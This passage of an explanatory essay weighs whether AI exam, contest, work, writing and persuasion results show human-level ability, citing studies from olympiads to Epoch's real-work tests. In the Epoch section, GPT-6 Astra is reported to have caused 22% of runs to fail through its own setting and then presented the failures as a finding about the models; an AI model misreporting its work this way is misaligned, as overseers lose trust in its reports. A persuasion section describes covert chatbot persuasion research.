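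Martínez's figures still show a very large improvement. GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 gained some 60 percentile points. The re-estimate also does not consistently lower GPT-4's results. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4's accuracy was 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt contained only an instruction to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when it included worked examples. That difference in prompts would move GPT-4 from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that half, about as large a change as the choice of comparison group makes.

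### From silver medal to full marks

GPT-4 got some of its worst results on school mathematics contests such as the AMC 10. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is far harder. Its contestants, all under 20, have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored one point too few for a gold medal, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The systems relied on software that checks formal proofs and took two to three days, far longer than people get.

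A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI wrote proofs in ordinary language and solved five problems each, for a gold-medal score of 35 points. About a tenth of the human contestants also reached gold, and five got full marks. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. OpenAI's grading was less official. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former olympiad medallists marked its proofs. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model had worked under contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

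One of the olympiad's official markers was unhappy with how companies sought marks that year. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be evaluated on the spot. Contestants' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among several markers. The complaint is about procedure and is not evidence that the proofs were wrong.

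In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the model from Xiaohongshu, a social network company also known as RedNote, was the lightest of a family of three. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds that companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to answer within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

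Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. That result needs more caution because marking proofs is difficult, as the chipmaker NVIDIA's official entry in 2026 shows. NVIDIA's models wrote 384 attempts at a problem in the first round, and other copies judged every attempt 16 times. The system kept revising its best attempts until one got full marks from all 16 judgments or the rounds ran out. Its AI judges put the final total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues found that a separate panel of AI judges had made the same mistake on the same two problems, so extra AI judges may not catch an error.

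The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models under stricter grading, which gave no points for a proof missing an essential step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still completed all six problems, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's work on long tasks. The weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of eighteen runs. One of them, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, so a reported score depends partly on the software around the model.

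A system's score also depends on computing power. NVIDIA's entry used about 4,800 hours of processor time on advanced chips, with many running at once, in a contest that gives a person nine hours. Its score therefore doesn't show that AI can reach human level with as few resources as a person uses.

AI systems have also improved quickly at programming contests. At the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams try to solve as many problems as possible, and the top four win gold medals, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final, while the best human team solved 11. Google's system also reached gold-medal level. Two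 and a half years earlier, GPT-4 was near the bottom of the Codeforces ratings.

These results are extraordinary, but both contests are for students. A model with a perfect olympiad score ties with the seven best of 666 contestants. That score can't show whether the model is better than a professional mathematician, because no one can score above 42.

### An exam written to be too hard for AI

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to make a test on which AI models would not already score near the maximum. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions that require graduate-level knowledge in subjects from physics to the humanities. They tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

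By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 54.9% in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. This is a large rise in about a year and a half, but part of it may reflect how the experts chose the questions. They threw out any that the models of the time could answer, which helped make the starting scores low. A new model can improve on those scores just by making different mistakes from the older ones.

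The exam also differs from the others in having no ordinary human candidates, so the model's 55.5% has no percentile. Nor does the score mean that the model is at just over half of human level, because no one person has graduate-level knowledge of all the subjects. A specialist might do much better than the model in one field and get almost nothing right in the rest.

### Why exams no longer separate the best models

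Exam writers match the difficulty of their questions to the people who will take the exam. A licensing exam for lawyers mainly needs to separate candidates just above the pass mark from those just below it, so it doesn't need questions that only one lawyer in a million could answer. When several models get nearly everything right, it is hard to tell from their few mistakes which is best.

If one model gets 1% of questions wrong and another gets 3% wrong, the second is three times as likely to make a mistake, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. On a 100-question exam they would average 99 and 97. But chance typically shifts the gap between their scores by about 2 points, as much as the real difference, so the worse model will often tie or win. The olympiad has only six problems, and it can't rank two models that both score the full 42 points.

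A stricter scoring rule can reveal some differences between models with similar scores. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored almost the same on a single try, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time. Exams for people rarely test this consistency, since a candidate normally answers each question once.

Evaluators have mostly responded by replacing the tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier overhaul by Artificial Analysis, made when GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models. The company kept Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also used CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems on which the best model scored 11.6%. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page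 listed the original versions of all three as "legacy" tests, along with the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics exam. Most of the nine tests now in the company's main index involve office work, programming or scientific problems, and none is a licensing or entrance exam.

Mathematicians can set models a harder test by giving them problems that nobody has solved. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. But a problem listed as unsolved may be an old exam question. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which turned out to have published solutions already. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that Erdős Problem 397 had been Problem 3 on the first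 day of China's 2012 olympiad selection test.

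## Does a high exam score mean the same for an AI as for a person?

People who pass the bar exam can usually do many things that the exam doesn't test, such as interviewing a frightened client or noticing that a page of a contract is missing. The second step of the usual argument is to infer that an AI model with a high score has wider abilities too.

### Why exams predict so much about people

Human abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across most kinds of mental test. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who score 2 standard deviations above the mean on the first test, ahead of about 98% of the population, will score on average 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation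 above the mean on the second, which is still ahead of about 84%.

Candidates also share a background. Everyone who sits the bar exam has spent more than twenty years finding their way around the world and dealing with other people. Exam writers take the skills learned that way for granted and test the ones that vary among candidates. They don't ask candidates to count the mugs in a photograph, because nearly everyone would get it right.

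Neither fact has to hold for a language model, because a correlation measured in people may not extend to a system that learns in a very different way. A calculator, for example, does long division quickly but can't read. Language models have far broader abilities than calculators, so their exam scores probably do predict something, but researchers have to find out what.

### Has the model seen the questions?

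Someone who read the exam paper the night before could get a high score without knowing much law. The equivalent problem for AI is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and people post exam questions online. A search of the training data, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4's exams, can miss a paraphrase or a translation, so researchers also look for signs of contamination in a model's answers.

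One way to test for memorisation is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. That strongly suggests memorisation, although a larger study would need to check that the newer problems weren't harder, for instance by comparing how many human contestants solved the problems in each group.

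Testing models on new questions avoids much of the problem. The perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad can't have come from memorised solutions, because the six problems were new. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check with a video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty, but the game is nearly ten years old and models know a lot about it. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, therefore also had models play this year's sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, and top human players also win more often, about 95% of games compared with an estimated 85% in the original. The comparison can't measure exactly how much prior knowledge helped, but a model that relied only on remembered advice should have done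 badly at the new game.

Another approach is to keep the material private. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) gives models programming tasks from companies' private code. The best system, based on Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. This doesn't show that contamination inflates scores on public tests, because there are only ten tasks and they are also hard in other ways, such as each company having its own rules.

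Researchers can also reword a question, changing the names or numbers but not the reasoning. A model that has memorised the old answer may repeat it when it is no longer correct. But a lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove contamination, because models can be unreliable even on new questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for *Humanity's First Exam* and found that models often answered one version correctly and failed a close variant.

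### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A high score on new questions may still reflect a narrower ability than the test's name suggests. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that if a benchmark for "intelligence" lacks construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The paper reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so for many of the others, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

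A badly made test can also make models look worse than they are, because a correct answer loses marks if the answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected the faulty questions in a set of fairly simple benchmarks, then looked for the hardest one that a model could complete without a mistake. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, so wrong answer keys had not caused all their errors.

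Psychologists have two standard checks of whether a test measures what it is meant to (construct validity), which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to 56 AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank candidates in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less closely. Much as with people, an AI model that beats another on one test will often beat it on others, so Epoch can sensibly merge many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the single number hides differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

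Even if models' exam scores correlated perfectly with their job performance, that wouldn't show how the models compare with people. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on an exam, and 5, 10 and 15 on a job on which competent employees score 100. The exam scores predict exactly which model will do the job best, and by how much, but even the best model is far from able to replace an employee.

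### Mistakes that people rarely make

*Humanity's First Exam* tests AI models for failures at skills that exam writers take for granted. Kelly and colleagues collected elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them by skill and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if people could solve it without special knowledge and at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal explains that the final 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout.

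The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Most of that drop comes from unreliability rather than a missing ability, because these models succeeded at least once in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this gap is just arithmetic. A person who got each question right 97% of the time, and slipped at random, would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. More unusually, most of the models' mistakes were in visual perception, where letting them reason for longer helped far less than on text. Bar exams don't test whether candidates can reliably read a sign, because almost any lawyer with normal eyesight can.

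Kelly and colleagues chose exam questions that a model had already got wrong, so the results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. After using Claude Fable 5.2 extensively, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors". He calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Both findings can be true, because a model that gets 97% of awkward questions right will seldom make a simple mistake in conversation. But if a job required fifty such answers in a row, the model would finish without an error only about 22% of the time, unless it caught and corrected its own mistakes.

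### From exam questions to real work

Exam candidates are given the questions, but part of most jobs is noticing problems that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 50 simulated tax jobs. In one, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condominium in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly said that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past about the end of August 2027. Its answer would have earned full marks on an exam. The omission is a real gap, though Surge AI sells training data and so has an interest in finding such gaps.

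*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on Epoch's own work and gives several reasons why benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. Benchmark makers often design tests to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people, and often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as a school might teach to the SAT.

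In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would use for an employee's work. A task would be fine to automate only if the work met 100%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

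The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own mistake had caused them. An exam question about the same experiment would normally have supplied a sound design.

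Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

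The test covers only a handful of tasks at one research group. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered will make the models look less useful than they are.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 scored only 1.7% on the index's 240 projects, despite scoring 57% on the abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. The best agent at the index's release scored 2.5%, but Claude Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's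 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### Where exam skill does carry over

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Models had already done very well on multiple-choice medical exams, but Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* quotes Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that "real patients don't come with ABC answer options", and describes how Microsoft made its test more realistic. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests to work towards a diagnosis. Several AI agents discuss each case like a panel of doctors.

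Microsoft published new results for MAI-DxO in the journal *Science* in October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

The emergency result is more convincing. The journal's cases are published, so some may have been in the models' training data, whereas the emergency cases come from a database of hospital records that researchers must apply to use. Hospitals would also normally send the hardest cases to specialists, but the study included no specialists. Neither result shows that patients would do better with the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes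 that this was a simulation and that a hospital study is planned.

Much of the improvement in Microsoft's AI diagnosis system came from stronger underlying models, and the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. These are general models that OpenAI didn't build specially for diagnosis. They got better at it as they got better at much else, as we would expect if the ability that exams measure carries over to medical work.

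Exam skill transferred similarly in mathematics, where models went from solving olympiad problems to finding new results such as the spanning-tree method. But a diagnosis and a proof, like an exam answer, are either right or wrong. At Epoch, the models did worst on tasks without a single right answer, such as designing an informative experiment. Exam skill seems to carry over best to work that resembles an exam, though these studies are too few to show how far it extends.

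### Stronger evidence of a trend than of a level

These problems distort comparisons between AI and people more than comparisons between successive models. Suppose an exam overstates every model's ability by 20 points. If an older model scored 40 and a newer one scores 90, the real gain is still 50 points, because both scores contain the same error. But a person with an accurate score of 75 is better than the newer model, whose real level is 70, even though the model's score is 15 points higher.

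The error will grow if developers train models more and more on exam-like questions, and part of the apparent progress will then be false. However, AI has also improved on tests where memorised answers are little help. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold, and the best score on Epoch's own work rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's index of benchmarks has also risen, with Claude Fable 5.2 setting a record of 174 in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. Exam scores are therefore strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, even if they exaggerate the size of some gains.

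A high exam score is much weaker evidence of general human-level ability in a model than in a person. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for solving a problem that theorists had failed to solve for decades, yet its work met only 65% of the standard that Epoch expects of its staff. A person who could supply those ideas would probably learn to do most of Epoch's tasks well, but we can't assume the same of a model.

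## What do writing tasks show about AI progress?

Writing tasks have no single correct answer. Two good obituaries of the same person may have almost no sentences in common, and no software can check which is better. If AI has improved at writing, its progress extends beyond exams, proofs and programs to at least one kind of work that nobody can grade automatically.

People also notice changes in writing, because they read and judge text every day. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that people use language models to generate a lot of fiction, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI. GPT-4's exam results in 2023 gave little indication of this, since its English essays scored no higher than GPT-3.5's.

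### How to score a text without an answer key

Teachers usually mark essays with a rubric, which lists qualities such as a clear structure and gives marks for each. The result still depends on who applies the rubric, as the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam essays showed.

In a blind paired comparison, a reader sees two texts without knowing who wrote them and picks the better one. For *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the titles of 50 published medical papers with ChatGPT's alternatives, and preferred ChatGPT's 61.8% of the time. Anyone can make such a choice, but it doesn't show how good either text is, because the reader has to pick one even if both are bad.

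Tests of AI writing must hide which texts came from AI, because knowing this changes how readers rate them. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers consistently rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower if they believed a machine had written them.

Researchers can also ask readers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text. This measures how well the machine imitates human writing, so a clumsy text can pass as human if people write clumsily too.

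AI models can also judge writing cheaply and quickly, but they tend to favour longer texts, the text they see first, and their own work. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, ChatGPT wrote a literature review to a university's marking guidelines and then gave it a mark of 85%. That mark is poor evidence of quality, so the studies below matter mainly because people judged the writing.

### From student essays to professional fiction

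Early comparisons used students' work. In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than students'. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted AI answers in five modules of a British psychology degree. The markers failed to detect 94% of them and, on average, graded them half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. But students write essays to show what they have learned, so beating them is weak evidence about professional writing.

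In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020), Köbis and Mossink found that readers could tell AI poems from human ones when the AI poems were chosen at random, but not when a person had picked the best ones. Readers preferred the human poems in both cases. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery reported that readers preferred the AI poems. Comparing the two studies clearly shows that AI poetry improved, but not by how much, because they used different poems and readers.

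Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had three AI models and 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, but no writer judged their own work.

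At first, the models had only instructions and a few examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt over the human one.

| | Writers, on style | Writers, on quality | General readers, on style | General readers, on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
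| AI with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI after fine-tuning | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. The odds ratio for the writers' verdict on style after fine-tuning, for example, is 8.16. If the AI excerpt wins 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85 and the human excerpt's are 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8.1. The same calculation in reverse gives the top row of the table.

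Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the models' bad habits, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues achieved this gain without a better underlying model. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

These results show that AI can match or beat trained writers at short imitations, but not that it can beat Rushdie. He didn't take part, and writing in an established style is easier than inventing one.

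Some tests have compared AI stories with the work of established authors. In 2025 the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each, four by AI and four by established authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, found a slight preference for two ChatGPT stories over one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but the study had only 20 readers.

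Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* describes the largest such test, a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published in the *New York Times* in March 2026. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred passages by Claude Opus 4.5 to ones by writers such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel, according to SmarterX. With so many readers, chance would normally shift that figure by only a fraction of a percentage point. But the human passages came from only five writers, so a different selection could easily have reversed the small lead.

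MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that in *Bot or not*, co-authored by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six complete short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. They rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. In two further experiments, 905 people did no better than chance at telling AI stories from human ones. Self-described experts on AI did better at this, but self-described experts on fiction didn't.

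### Passing for a person in conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In the original version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Judges correctly identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time.

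For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

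Both models needed detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without them, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, and GPT-5, with the same instructions, won 59%.

The result is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing expected. Judges mostly made small talk, and only 12% asked about the kind of knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. A model therefore has to hide part of its ability in order to win, because doing mathematics far better than people would reveal that it is a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how well a machine fits people's idea of a human, which explains how a model can beat real people at it.

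People can still sometimes tell a language model's writing from a person's. *A moral Turing test* (2026) asked participants whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They were right more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and see how much it changed.

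*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on ten British political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how many more points AI moved it.

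| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research, and the best persuaders won up to £1,000. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

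AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

By this measure AI is superhuman at persuasion by text, at least compared with the experts who took part. Its advantage came from speed and volume. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The AI made about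 37 checkable claims per conversation, while even the coached debaters made fewer than five. Producing more claims faster is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence of better arguments or judgement.

AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

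A high score in an experiment doesn't guarantee much influence in ordinary life either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Among other participants, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted support by 21 points.

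The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the stealth group never had one that mentioned basic income. The experiment shows that an ability can have a far smaller effect in the world than in a test, which is consistent with the finding that AI is very persuasive.

### What short blind tests miss

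In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers preferred the quality of excerpts from AI models that hadn't been fine-tuned, while trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. Unlike the general readers, the writers tended to reject text that an AI detector would flag. Clichés and similar features explained only about 16% of the writers' dislike of such text, so it isn't clear what else they noticed.

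General readers also disagreed with each other. Before fine-tuning, their agreement on quality was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them would have picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. The writers' agreement was 0.41, and it rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning. The majority view of general readers can tell a publisher what might sell, but individual verdicts vary so much that it is hard to say these readers are all judging the same thing when they judge quality.

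Another weakness of AI writing is sameness, which a paired comparison can't detect. Suppose a model writes a thousand stories that all end with the same reconciliation on a beach. Each might beat a human story if no reader sees more than one or two, but someone who read fifty would be bored. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites research on the lack of variety in AI plots, including a study that found GPT-4o-mini's stories were alike and tended to favour stability over change. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite evidence that stories people write with AI's help are also less varied as a group. A great writer's value lies partly in doing what others don't, so sameness counts against AI more than the win rates suggest.

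Most of the tests were also very short. The writer Ben Mauk objected to the *New York Times* quiz, arguing that literature doesn't work one paragraph at a time, and FlowingData (2026) guessed that longer passages would favour human writers "for now". A novelist has to remember in chapter thirty what a character was hiding in chapter two. Chakrabarty and colleagues judged that the models of the time couldn't control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though they expected later ones to manage it. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, ChatGPT needed twelve separate prompts to produce a review of about 3,000 words, and parts of it lacked depth. But it finished in 15 minutes, while a medical student spent seven and a half hours on a review of similar standard.

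Book sales provide some evidence about whole works. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* reports that Chakrabarty studied more than 14,000 self-published titles, and those with signs of AI use sold less than the others. Readers may like AI books less, or people who generate a book in a weekend may put less effort into editing and selling it. Also, a detector that misses 97% of excerpts from fine-tuned models would probably classify the best AI books as human.

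Literary prizes are just as hard to interpret, and the following cases don't show that a model working alone can win a major one. Japan's Hoshi award, which allows AI, received 2,107 entries for its 2026 prizes. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the organisers counted 491 as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another had started from ChatGPT's text and corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic. An AI detector also flagged three winning stories from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, but Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) points out that such tools are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English.

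### Could anyone show that AI writes better than the best writers?

AI has improved at tasks that no program can check. Readers used to prefer human poems and now prefer AI ones. Judges once spotted the machine nine times out of ten, but now they often choose it over the person. This is good evidence that AI's improvement isn't limited to mathematics and programming.

But people can still check the quality of writing. A reader can pick the better of two paragraphs in a minute, and developers can use thousands of these choices to train a model. They can also train it on good books, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. Progress in writing therefore shows that AI can improve where people supply examples or judgments. It is weaker evidence about work whose quality takes years to judge.

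Whether AI is better than the best writers depends on the kind of writing. For changing a stranger's opinion in a quarter of an hour, Hackenburg and colleagues' method gives an answer, though a better debater could still prove it wrong. A fair test of novels would need readers who finish whole books without knowing who wrote them. That would be difficult with the most admired authors, because good readers would recognise their work. Someone would also have to decide whose taste counts, since trained writers and general readers gave opposite verdicts on the same excerpts.

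Trained writers generally prefer a fine-tuned model's short imitations of famous authors to those written by other trained writers. But the model learned from the famous authors' books, and nobody can give it books by someone better. To surpass those authors, it would need some other guide to quality. Readers' judgements are an uncertain guide because readers disagree so much.

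## Is there a reason for progress to stop at human level?

AI could run out of better examples in any subject it learns from human text, just as it could in fiction. This possibility is the main reason to doubt step 4 of the usual argument, that nothing stops AI's progress at human level.

### Why a model trained on people might level off

Developers first train a language model to predict what a person would write next. If people often make a certain mistake, a model that predicts them well will make it too. This training rewards the model for matching its sources, not for improving on them.

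Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the argument in exact form. Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions, and expert *i* has an average score of *R*ᵢ. A model that imitates the whole group perfectly will answer each question as a randomly chosen expert would, so its average score is

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*.

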